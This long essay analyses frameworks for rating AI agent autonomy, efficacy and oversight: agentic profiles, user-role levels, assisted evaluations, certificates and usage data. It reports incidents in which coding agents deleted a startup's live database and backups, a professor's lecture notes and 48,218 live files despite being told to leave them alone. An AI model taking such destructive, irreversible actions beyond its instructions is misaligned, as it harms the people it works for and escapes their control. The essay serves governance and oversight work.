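In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said a single call to the cloud provider's programming interface deleted the database and all its volume-level backups (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*). The OECD's AI incident monitor records a 30-hour outage (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

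TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model. The provider, Railway, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data and allowed one call to delete both without confirmation. Its access tokens also had such broad permissions that a mistake in staging, where developers test changes, could affect the live system.

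None of the preprint's three environments fits this case. The database was not a simulation, because real businesses were using it. It was not a mediated environment, because no person stood between the call and the deletion. A physical environment contains tangible objects, and a database is not tangible in any useful sense. The rest of that definition fits well, though, because the agent acted directly and nobody could simply reset the result.

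The same problem affects one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own examples of why efficacy matters. They contrast a financial adviser that only recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions. The first belongs in a mediated environment, but the second needs no human intermediary and acts on nothing tangible.

Their rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests how they might have rated the PocketOS deletion. They give the model E.3 because it acts mainly in a mediated environment, but add that it can shape the world more directly through calls to programming interfaces. If direct calls count as mediated, the PocketOS deletion is intermediate impact in a mediated environment, or E.3. If the physical environment matters because changes there are direct and lasting, the deletion is E.4, the same as a self-driving car. The second reading seems better for governance, since the lack of a human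 intermediary is what made the deletion hard to stop. A separate category for live digital systems, weighted like the physical one, would avoid stretching either definition.

Safin and Balta have a scale that handles this case more naturally. Alongside their version of the five user roles, they grade an agent's agency by what it can reach:

| Safin and Balta's agency level | What the agent can do |
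|---|---|
| 1 | Reason over text that someone supplies |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, with no access to external systems |
| 3 | Read external sources without changing them |
| 4 | Make external changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Make external changes that are costly to undo, such as payments or final submissions |

The PocketOS agent would be at the top, but so would an agent that can only submit one form, provided that the submission is hard to withdraw. An assessor would want to know both how large an effect is and how reversible it is, but Safin and Balta don't record size, and the efficacy matrix only hints at reversibility.

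Reversibility also depends on where the agent is working. Safin and Balta define it by the tool and how hard an action is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised the action. In 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update page numbers, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. PocketOS could not restore its data as easily and began rebuilding it by hand. The deletions were similar, but Baude's did less harm because his files had a separate backup.

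### The published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate the framework with four systems that were familiar in early 2025. Their ratings describe only the versions from that time.

| System | Profile | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3/E.1/GC.2/G.1 | Chooses moves alone, but people start and end games; cannot affect anything outside Go |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2/E.2/GC.3/G.3 | Answers alone, but people prompt it and check its output; acts only through them |
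| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3/E.3/GC.4/G.3 | Carries out long sequences of actions and can operate a computer |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4/E.4/GC.4/G.2 | Drives without human control, with remote help in unusual cases; moves through real traffic |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade, but Claude is two grades higher on each of the other dimensions. A rule based only on autonomy would treat a program confined to a board game the same as one that can operate a browser.

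Profiles also make it harder to rank agents by how agentic they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and Waymo is at least as high as AlphaGo. The other three pairs have no clear order. For example, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. A regulator who wanted a single ranking would have to decide how to weigh generality against efficacy, which the framework sensibly leaves open.

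Some ratings are easy to dispute. AlphaGo gets E.1 because it cannot change the rules of Go, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say it has complete mastery within them. An assessor who treated the board as the environment and winning as control of it could argue for E.3. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3, the grade for splitting a complex goal into subgoals, although they say it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are complex enough. The profiles are most convincing as rough descriptions of large differences between systems, and a dispute over one grade should not matter much.

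### A profile for a 2026 coding agent

Claude Code is a more recent example. If a developer runs it in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts, and gives it write access to live working files, a reasonable profile would be A.4/E.4/GC.4/G.4, though some of these ratings are more certain than others.

The A.4 autonomy rating is fairly secure for Auto mode. A system at A.4 does everything alone in certain circumstances and returns to its principal's oversight outside them. Auto mode works in much the same way, since the agent continues while the classifier finds nothing to block, and the prompts normally return after repeated blocks. A.2 or A.3 would better describe Manual mode, where the developer approves most edits and commands.

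For efficacy, a profile records what the agent can affect and how lasting the effects are. Staufer and colleagues note that command-line agents act by editing files and running commands in a terminal. In an incident described in TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer reportedly asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. One test environment contained 614 "junctions", which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location. When the agent cleaned them out, it followed them to the live files and deleted 48,218 in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that the version-control system Git needed to restore them, and the developer had no remote copy.

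The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. But any agent that can run commands on a live machine could easily do what the post describes. The agent itself made the changes, which were large and lasting. This supports intermediate impact and a rating of E.4 if direct action on live data counts like physical action. Under the narrower precedent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rating would be E.3. In an isolated container with disposable copies of the files, the same agent would get E.2, for intermediate impact in a simulated environment.

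GC.4 fits because the work involves many subgoals that depend on one another. The developer in the TechRadar story had eleven repair jobs running, each with its own copying, fixing and testing, and ten went smoothly. The instruction to leave the originals alone is also the kind of constraint that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say makes a goal more complex. The eleventh job's failure is evidence about reliability, which the profile does not rate.

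GC.5 is harder to rule out for Claude Code than it looks. The grade requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit, which Claude Code does not obviously do, and to interpret underspecified objectives, which is now routine. Staufer and colleagues included an agent in their index only if it could cope with underspecified instructions. They counted this ability as part of generality, while the preprint places it in the top grade of a different dimension.

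Generality is the least certain rating. Staufer and colleagues included Claude Code because it can do general-purpose work through code, and excluded GitHub Copilot as a narrow coding tool. An agent that can read documents, analyse data, search for information and write prose and programs plausibly covers most human cognitive domains, which would make it G.4. But there is no standard list of domains or pass mark for each, and an assessor who wanted evidence of success in most of them could reasonably assign G.3.

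Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this agent is one grade higher on three dimensions but has the same grade for goal complexity. The equal grades may be due more to the coarseness of the scale than to a similarity between the agents. An agent that balances many subgoals over an hour and one that does so over a week can both be at GC.4, and the next grade up is unbounded. Plan length would distinguish them, so it is worth reporting next to the grade.

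### How the A grades differ from the L levels

The autonomy part of a profile doesn't match the five user roles of Feng and colleagues. Lassiter and Bent class Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A grades as levels of the agent's task performance, and Feng and colleagues' L scale as levels of the user's role. Each A grade starts with what the system can do unaided, though most also mention what remains for the principal, while each L level starts with what the developer has left the user to do.

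| A grade | Nearest user role | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | None | Even an L1 agent may offer suggestions unprompted |
| A.1 | L1, operator | An agent with only one task can also run with nobody watching |
| A.2 | L2, collaborator | Both principals can take over, but a collaborator also does part of the work |
| A.3 | L3, consultant, or L4, approver | "Input" could mean advice or a simple yes |
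| A.4 | L4, approver, or L5, observer | The principal may or may not have a way to answer the agent |
| A.5 | L5, observer | An L5 user keeps an emergency off-switch; A.5 allows no control |

Even specialists match levels across the scales differently. Staufer and colleagues, who include Feng, say that A.3 corresponds to L2. Yet an A.3 system does most tasks alone and turns to its principal for critical decisions, so the principal's role sounds more like that of a consultant or approver than a collaborator. A law with a threshold at A.3 and guidance with one at L2 might therefore cover different agents, even if their drafters believed they had chosen the same level.

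The gap is biggest for the calculator agent. Nobody checks its sums, so it is at L5. On the A scale, it fits A.1 because it can do only one task, but it also fits A.5 if "all tasks" means all the tasks it has. The preprint doesn't specify which tasks count, so the same agent could be rated near the bottom of the scale or at the top.

The two frameworks differ less on AlphaGo. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it at A.3 partly because people have to start and end its games. For Feng and colleagues, starting an agent is part of being a user and doesn't affect the level. Someone who starts a game and then watches AlphaGo choose every move is close to an observer.

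An A grade can account for oversight by people other than the user, which an L level misses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo A.4 in part because remote staff monitor the cars and may help in unusual cases. In Feng and colleagues' sense, however, the user is the passenger, who requested the ride and does little but watch, regardless of what the remote staff do.

A capable agent that must ask before every step creates the opposite problem. Its developer has chosen a low or middling L level, but its A grade depends on how "can" is read. The grade might be A.4 if "can" covers what the agent could do with its restrictions lifted, and lower if it covers only what the agent may do as deployed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem to mean the deployed agent, since they rate products rather than models, but they justify several ratings by citing abilities.

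Some later work has widened the gap by defining autonomy almost entirely as ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy as the most complex task it can complete from start to finish above a set success rate, which is very close to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call goal complexity. By this definition, the calculator agent has hardly any autonomy, and removing every safeguard from a mediocre agent would not make it more autonomous.

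*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, merges the approaches more evenly by adapting the scales of Feng and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Morris and colleagues into one. A person always owns the goal but hands over more of the work of reaching it at each level. The agent first takes on execution, then forming tasks, then breaking down goals, and finally interpreting them. The combined scale is easy to follow, but it assumes that planning ability and independence rise together. An agent that interprets a vague goal and draws up an elaborate plan, then waits for approval at every step, has high planning ability but little independence.

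A developer can quickly change an agent's L level by adding a question or removing a button. An A grade, if it refers to ability, is more of a warning about what could happen if the restrictions failed, but goal complexity and generality already cover much of that risk. So there is a good case for using the user's role as the autonomy entry in a profile, which would make Claude Code in auto mode roughly L4/E.4/GC.4/G.4. Each entry would then add information that the others lack, although the assessor would need a separate note for overseers who are not users, such as Waymo's remote staff.

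### When a changed agent needs a new profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's profile can change over time, and that two agents built on the same model can have very different profiles. Tools affect a profile most directly, since an agent that gains access to a programming interface can do things it could previously only recommend. Access to outside knowledge can raise goal complexity, because the agent no longer depends only on what it learned in training. Better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity by helping the agent get past obstacles without guidance. Memory also raises goal complexity, since an agent that forgets each session cannot pursue a goal that lasts for months.

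The same software can have different profiles in different deployments. Safin and Balta give the example of one model with read-only access to a database in one organisation and write access in another. Developers can also reduce an agent's reach without removing a tool. They can build limits into the tool so that it rejects a forbidden request whatever the model does, or have the agent write to a draft that somebody must confirm before it becomes the official record.

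Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users causes a "dramatic" spike in efficacy. That is surely right, but their matrix would not show the spike, because each copy of the agent would have the same impact in the same type of environment as before. Scale is one of the additions they suggest, and their example makes it look necessary.

They therefore ask when one agent becomes a different agent. They compare this to a similar question in software licensing, set no threshold, and recommend reappraising each deployment regularly. Feng and colleagues are stricter about the certificates they propose. A change to an agent's specifications or environment, such as a new tool that can manipulate a database, could invalidate its certificate. They would allow a quicker review for minor updates.

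Regular reviews alone would miss a dangerous tool that a developer added the day after a review, while reviewing every change would be unworkable for products that change every week. Safin and Balta's account of agency suggests a more selective trigger. They say that a new tool increases an agent's agency only if it lets the agent accomplish something in its task that it could not before. Permission to delete records would almost certainly meet this test, but a second search engine may not. A developer could write a new profile whenever a change extends what the agent can accomplish or removes a person's chance to stop it, and keep scheduled reviews for things that build up gradually, such as memory.

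One profile does not fit every mode of an agent with adjustable settings. A Claude Code user can switch from Manual mode to auto mode with a keystroke, and no reviewer reassesses the agent when this happens. The developer could publish a profile for each mode, or a single profile for the most permissive configuration a user can reach.

Even with a careful trigger, an assessor who looked only at changes to the agent would have missed the PocketOS deletion. An error in the test area reached the live database because an access token already allowed it. An assessor who rated the agent on the test area alone would have called its environment simulated and its efficacy about E.2. The rating has to cover every system the agent's credentials can open, including those nobody meant it to use.

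## How can anyone tell what level an agent operates at?

An assessor can assign an agent a level by testing it with a user standing by, inspecting its code, reading what its developer has published, or measuring how people use it. These methods use different evidence, so they can produce different levels for the same agent.

| Method | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test with a standby user | The least help an agent needs to reach a set success rate | Questions the agent asks without needing to |
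| Code inspection | Limits and approval steps in the software | What the agent asks, and how users respond |
| Expert rating from public documents | Controls and settings that the developer describes | Undocumented controls and actual behaviour |
| Measurement of real use | How long agents run and how often people step in | What users could have done but didn't |

### The assisted evaluation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's level can change while its abilities stay the same. If so, ordinary benchmarks cannot reveal that level. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent works on benchmark tasks while a standby user, either a person or another AI agent, helps when asked and records the help. The aim is to find the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed.

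1. The assessor chooses the tasks and a success threshold, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it is L5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again while the user does what an L4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions.
4. If it still falls short, the user adds L3 interactions, such as advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches T.
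5. The assessor compares the record of the user's involvement with the descriptions of the five levels and assigns one.

Assessing an L1 agent takes five rounds, which is a lot of work. To save effort, the assessor can start at the level they expect and then reduce or increase the user's involvement depending on the result.

Suppose an assessor tests a travel-booking agent against a threshold of 80% of bookings completed. The agent completes 62% alone, 74% when a user answers its approval requests, and 83% when the user also advises it on preferences, so it gets L3. The developer then installs a better model but keeps the same tools, interface and instructions about when to ask. The agent now completes 85% of bookings alone, so it gets L5.

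### Does the test measure autonomy or capability?

The jump from L3 to L5 is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because the user's role in the design is the same and only the agent's competence has changed.

Feng and colleagues want to measure how much user involvement an agent requests, but their procedure measures how much it needs. These can differ, since an agent that asks before every purchase may not need the answers, and an overconfident agent may need help but never ask for it. If an overconfident agent scores 62% alone and gives the user no way to contribute, further rounds cannot raise its score, so the test never assigns it a level. Yet it is L5 by the definition of the five roles, and is the kind of agent a regulator would most want to find.

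Feng and colleagues could reply that they never denied that capability influences autonomy. They could add that an agent that must wait for approval would get stuck in the first round, when nobody answers, however good its model is. The travel agent can reach L5 only because it carries on without an answer, so perhaps its requests never constrained it much. This is a fair defence of the test for agents with compulsory approval steps, but not for agents designed to seek advice they can do without.

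A better reply is that the test shows which level an agent's performance can support, while the developer still chooses the level. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse satellite images during crises, keeps the five user roles as a design choice but specifies the evidence each one requires. An L3 agent, for instance, must succeed consistently on replays of past events and decline to answer when it should. The paper concludes that the evidence in its field does not yet support L4. On this reading, the better travel agent remains at L3 until somebody redesigns it, and its score of 85% is evidence that L5 might be acceptable.

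Under that reading, however, the test no longer serves one of its purposes. Feng and colleagues also want it to let third parties verify a developer's claim about an agent's level, which matters for the certificates they propose. To verify that an agent stays at L3, an assessor has to check that it consults its user when it should, including on tasks it could finish alone.

### How much depends on the threshold

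The original travel agent is L5 if the threshold is 60%, L4 at 70%, L3 at 80%, and L2 or lower at 90%. No threshold is obviously correct, because an 80% completion rate might be fine for suggesting restaurants but far too low for making payments. *Trust Before Autonomy* sensibly leaves the choice of threshold to the organisation that will use the agent, so two assessors' levels are comparable only if they used similar thresholds and tasks.

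A higher threshold also makes agents look less autonomous, because they need more help to pass. If a regulator raised the threshold out of caution and gave lighter duties to agents at lower levels, the weaker agents would end up with lighter duties. The problem disappears if the result is the highest level that an agent's performance can justify, since a higher threshold then restricts the agent more.

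Chance also affects the travel agent's scores. If they came from 100 independent tasks, the usual 95% margin of error would put the 83% score anywhere from about 76% to 90%, and the 74% score from about 65% to 83%. Both ranges include the 80% threshold, so the assessor couldn't confidently tell L3 from L4. OSWorld, one of the larger benchmarks that Feng and colleagues mention, has 369 computer tasks, and even with that many, the range for the 83% score would extend just below 80%. About 1,000 tasks would be enough in this example, but the assessor would have to run them in every round.

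### Has anyone carried out the test?

Nobody appears to have published an assisted evaluation that follows the procedure above. The closest study is *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents on the same tasks with different amounts of human participation. A language model, GPT-4.1, played the human. The benchmark has 397 tasks in six areas, including airline bookings, coding and research.

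In the most relevant experiment, an agent that also used GPT-4.1 worked alone, then in an equal partnership, and then with a simulated human who volunteered relevant information at a fixed point:

| Human participation | Coding tasks completed | Research tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 13.3% |
| Equal partnership | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Human volunteers information | 63.5% | 70.0% |

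With a threshold of 60%, an assisted evaluation would give this agent different levels for different work, because it would need a human in the most active role for coding but only an equal partner for research. Wu and colleagues left out the setting in which a human only confirms key steps, so we can't tell from their results whether an approver would have been enough.

More help did not always improve the results. When the human began volunteering information, the agent completed 27 tasks that it had failed in equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had completed in equal partnership. On airline tasks, its success rate fell from 16.1% alone to 9.7% with a partner. The assisted evaluation increases human involvement until the agent passes, so it works best if extra help doesn't worsen the agent's results.

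The type of help also mattered. On tasks that required authorisation, a human who could only approve, veto or take over actions prevented every unauthorised action, while a human who could only answer questions prevented them in 51% of cases. Answering questions was more useful when the agent lacked information. The steps from approval to advice to collaboration therefore partly change the type of help, rather than only increasing the amount.

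In one case, an agent failed to ask for help it needed. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a final proposal on 86.7% of the research tasks in equal partnership, but it made little use of its partner, and none of its proposals met the standard for success.

The choice of standby user can also change the level. Wu and colleagues kept the agent and setting fixed and found that varying the simulated human's personality changed the success rate by up to 21.8 percentage points in coding and 33.4 in research. The coding difference is almost twice the gain from having the human volunteer information.

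Simulated users make it affordable to repeat a test many times, but they introduce errors. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared agents' success rates with real and simulated users on customer-service tasks and found simulated users to be unreliable substitutes for real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that three existing sets of checks did not detect when a simulated user favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and rankings. It also lists excessive helpfulness as a known fault of simulated users. In an assisted evaluation, a simulated approver that volunteered information could help an agent pass the L4 round where a real approver would only have clicked yes or no.

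### Inspecting the code

Code inspection does not require a standby user. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code of ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They did not run the agents, so the method is inexpensive, cannot cause harm during the assessment, and could in principle cover thousands of applications.

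The study looked for settings that reveal five attributes, and graded each attribute as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two attributes concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and whether it works in a restricted environment. The other three concern oversight: how the developer limits exchanges between agents, when the agent consults a person, and what users can see of its activity. In AutoGen, for example, a single setting determines whether an agent seeks human input always, never, or only when deciding whether to stop. Seven of the ten applications were graded as higher autonomy on consulting a person because their agents never consulted the user.

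Three researchers scored the applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools outside the framework.

An agent's setting for human input is limited evidence of its level. Cihon and colleagues note that one agent may talk to the user while several others work without any human input. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, though both might have the same setting. An L1 agent might also have the same setting as an L4 agent whose user approves every step. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but their main objection is that it misses how users and agents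 interact. Code inspection can also miss habits from the model's training, such as asking a question when a request is unclear.

Code inspection is much better than testing at confirming hard limits. If the software refuses to send a payment until a person approves it, an inspector can verify that directly, whereas a test might never include a payment. But the inspector needs access to the code, and Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products in their index were fully closed. A regulator could demand access, but an independent researcher usually cannot.

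### Rating agents from public documents

Outsiders can more easily rate an agent from its documentation, as Staufer and colleagues did for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The AI Agent Index website summarises the levels by type of product:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser | 5 | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise | 13 | L1 to L2 during design, L3 to L5 once deployed |

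The ranges are useful generalisations but poor substitutes for individual ratings. For example, Claude Code counts as a chat agent, but the index rates it L1 to L4. A rule that treated every chat product as L3 or below would not account for Claude Code operating at L4.

Seven of the index's authors rated the agents by reading public documents and, where possible, trying the products' interfaces. Each rater covered certain categories of information for all the agents, which probably made the autonomy levels more consistent across products. It also made the levels depend heavily on how one or two people understood the scale. For platforms that let customers build agents, the raters assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up.

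At least one other rater reviewed each entry. The raters found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. Staufer and colleagues then used a language model to look for errors and invited the companies to comment, though only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

Those checks probably caught many factual mistakes, but the low rate of discrepancies is weak evidence that raters would agree on an autonomy level. The rate covers all 45 types of information, including prices and places of incorporation, and reviewing somebody else's answer is easier than reaching the same answer independently. The paper gives no measure of agreement for autonomy levels alone.

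Related studies suggest that agreement between raters depends on what they judge. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) used a five-level scale to classify developers' written explanations of how much AI autonomy they would accept. Agreement between the researchers was 0.94 on a version of kappa. *DelegationBench* (2026) had three people read 156 scenarios and decide whether an agent should act, ask, make a request or refuse. Their agreement was only 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, and rose to 0.54 when the only choice was whether the agent should act.

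Rating an agent from documents probably involves both easy and hard judgements. L5 is easy to recognise if the manual says that users can only switch the agent off, but L3 is much harder to separate from L4 when the manual says that the agent "may ask for input". A future index could have two people assign levels independently, then publish how often they agreed before any discussion.

### Measuring real use

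Usage data is needed to show what people do with a product, since documents and code describe only what it allows. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions and 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measured each "turn" from when the agent began working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted.

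The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks that better models cannot fully explain it and that users were giving agents less autonomy than the agents could handle.

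Experience also changed how people supervised the agent. New users let it run without manually approving any actions (full auto-approval) in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns for users with around ten sessions to about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

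That interpretation is plausible, but the logs do not record how closely users were watching. When a turn ends without an interruption, the user may have followed every step and approved, or may not have been watching at all. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Turn length is a weak guide to an agent's level. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, so its turns get shorter even if its user does no more than before. A user can watch and redirect an agent throughout a 45-minute turn, while the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted a live database in nine seconds. The 45-minute figure shows that some people let agents work for a long time without stopping them, but not what those people could have done during that time.

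Auto-approval is closer to what the five roles describe, though it depends on the product's default settings. Many Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode instead of Manual mode, so measured auto-approval could rise sharply even if users have not become more trusting.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 35% of the agent's own stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request, both of which put the user in the role of a consultant. Another 12% were to request credentials or access and 11% were to get approval or confirmation, which are typical of the approver role. People using one product therefore fill both roles, which a single level would hide. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

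For customers' own agents, Anthropic could see individual actions but not whole sessions. Claude classified 73% of the actions as having some human involvement. Manual checks showed that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, but people may also have reviewed an agent's work later, which the data would not show. Claude also scored each action's autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic treats these scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, and they are not mapped to the five user roles.

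An assessor who scores transcripts also has to keep autonomy separate from success. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has an AI judge score how independently an agent completed a job. The judge deducts points for unnecessary steering, but not for essential questions, such as requests for information that only the user has. But the score also depends on how much of the job the agent finished, so a better model can raise an agent's autonomy score even if the agent's design stays the same, as with the invented travel agent.

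Usage data is most valuable for checking whether people perform the roles a design gives them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice deliberate errors, which the system blocks before they can do damage. Under the SAE standard for vehicles, by contrast, a driver who neglects a role still has it. An assessor can accommodate both views by recording the assigned role and, separately, how well people perform it.

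Asking users how much they delegate is a poor substitute for observing them. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals worked on the same data-science task with the same coding agent and model. Their stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they remained. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, partly to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct the agent successfully.

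Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent exercises, so tests before release cannot fully describe it. Autonomy can still be treated as a design decision if that decision is about which roles are available. For Claude Code, the index's range of L1 to L4 describes the available roles, and the usage data roughly indicates how often people choose the more autonomous settings. A regulator deciding which safeguards the product must have should look at the top of the range, because any user may be able to reach it. Estimating how much harm to expect also requires knowing how often users reach it.

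## How can safeguards be scaled to an agent's autonomy?

A safeguard can be a person watching the agent, a limit on what it can do, a test before release, or a rule for a whole industry. In their preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each rating in an agentic profile to a different kind of safeguard:

| Dimension | What it helps decide | Near the bottom of the scale | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
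| Autonomy | How closely to monitor the agent | Periodic review (A.1) | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent (A.4) |
| Efficacy | How strict the safety requirements should be | Basic controls for an agent in a sealed simulation | Comprehensive safety measures and impact assessments for robots, vehicles and critical infrastructure |
| Goal complexity | How to verify that the agent does what people want | Compare its output with its instructions (GC.1) | Advanced methods for checking work that people cannot easily judge |
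| Generality | How widely the rules should apply | Rules for one sector | Rules that span several sectors |

Complex goals make an agent's work harder to verify. An assessor can check an agent's summaries directly by comparing them with ones people wrote, but it is much harder to check whether a long plan made the right trade-offs. For agents with complex goals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest scalable oversight, which can split an evaluation into layers that people can manage, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model. Generality affects how broadly the rules should apply, because a general agent can spread a problem from one sector to another, while a narrow agent mostly causes problems in its own field.

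The preprint describes safeguards for the ends of each scale but gives little detail about the middle, and it doesn't explain how to combine the four sets. The combination matters for a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. That agent would probably rate A.4, so it would get continuous monitoring with an override. But the deletion took nine seconds, and someone watching would have had to understand the command and stop it in that time. When an agent can do lasting damage that quickly, a limit that takes effect beforehand is more useful than closer monitoring. Efficacy should therefore influence the type of supervision as well as the safety requirements.

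### How an autonomy certificate would work

An autonomy certificate would turn a level into a formal limit. As *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes it, the certificate is a digital document from a third party, stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment. The agent's metadata would include the certificate so that other developers and other agents could read it. Feng and colleagues propose the following procedure:

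1. The developer prepares an "autonomy case" for a particular level.
2. The developer gives the certifier this case and a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing.
3. The certifier runs its own private evaluations to check that the agent meets the objectives in the case.
4. If it does, the certifier issues a certificate for that level. If it doesn't, the certifier asks for a revised agent, a revised case, or both.

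An autonomy case is modeled on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case states objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. An autonomy case has the same parts but is meant to show only that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. For an L3 travel agent, one objective might be that it always consults the user before choosing between itineraries. The evidence might include records of test bookings and code that blocks payment until the user has replied.

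Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could prepare an agent's autonomy case and safety case together. The autonomy case could then serve as part of the safety case. But on its own it provides little evidence of safety, because an agent can consult its user faithfully and still give bad advice.

It is also difficult to prove by testing that an agent operates at "no higher" than a given level. If the travel agent consults its user in all of 300 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on how often it skips the consultation is still about 1%. Over 100,000 bookings, that could mean 1,000 unapproved choices, even if the tests closely resemble real use. Certifiers would therefore probably need to check that the code forces the agent to stop and consult the user, as well as test the agent.

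A certificate would help developers decide which parts of an agent to test most carefully. At L4 and L5, they might focus on long-term planning, and at L2 and L3, on the components that control when and how the agent asks the user for feedback.

Certificates could also help developers combine agents from different companies. If every agent in a system were L1, they would all wait for instructions. If every agent were L5, they might communicate so little that people would find the system hard to steer, debug or audit. Feng and colleagues expect a mixture of levels, or many L2 agents, to work better. But if an L5 agent uses an L4 agent, the L5 agent gives the approvals and no human need see them, even though the other agent is correctly certified as L4.

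### When one click separates L4 from L5

Feng and colleagues raise a related problem with companies' safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks match safeguards to dangerous abilities, and the versions they cite use an AI system's ability to complete certain tasks autonomously as a threshold. In their example, an L5 agent earns revenue by itself, while an L4 agent fails to do so because it stops for approval. A framework might treat the L4 agent as safer, but if it needs only one approval to earn the revenue, the two agents pose similar risks.

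They present this as a reason to study autonomy in more detail, with the help of certificates. It is also a reason not to read a certificate as a risk rating. Suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions in every thousand. An approver who refuses nine of them lets one through, while an approver who accepts everything lets through all ten, as many as would occur at L5. The agent would be certified at L4 in both cases.

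Capping an agent at L4, where the user is an approver, could reduce accidents without doing much to prevent deliberate misuse. An approver may catch the agent's mistakes, but a user who wants to commit fraud will approve the fraudulent steps. Preventing such misuse is a large part of what safety frameworks are for.

### Who would issue certificates, and why would developers want them?

Feng and colleagues suggest that certifiers could be government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, non-profits such as METR, or companies. They don't say why developers would apply for certification. A developer whose product sells because it needs no supervision has little reason to pay for a certificate that limits its autonomy. If the developer also chooses the certifier, the certifier has a commercial reason to be lenient.

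Customers could provide some of the pressure. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes security standards, announced that companies in its public registry could display a trustmark if they were certified under AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. The trustmark is meant to help businesses identify certified suppliers. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against the standard and so a commercial interest in it, says that auditors must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it can be certified.

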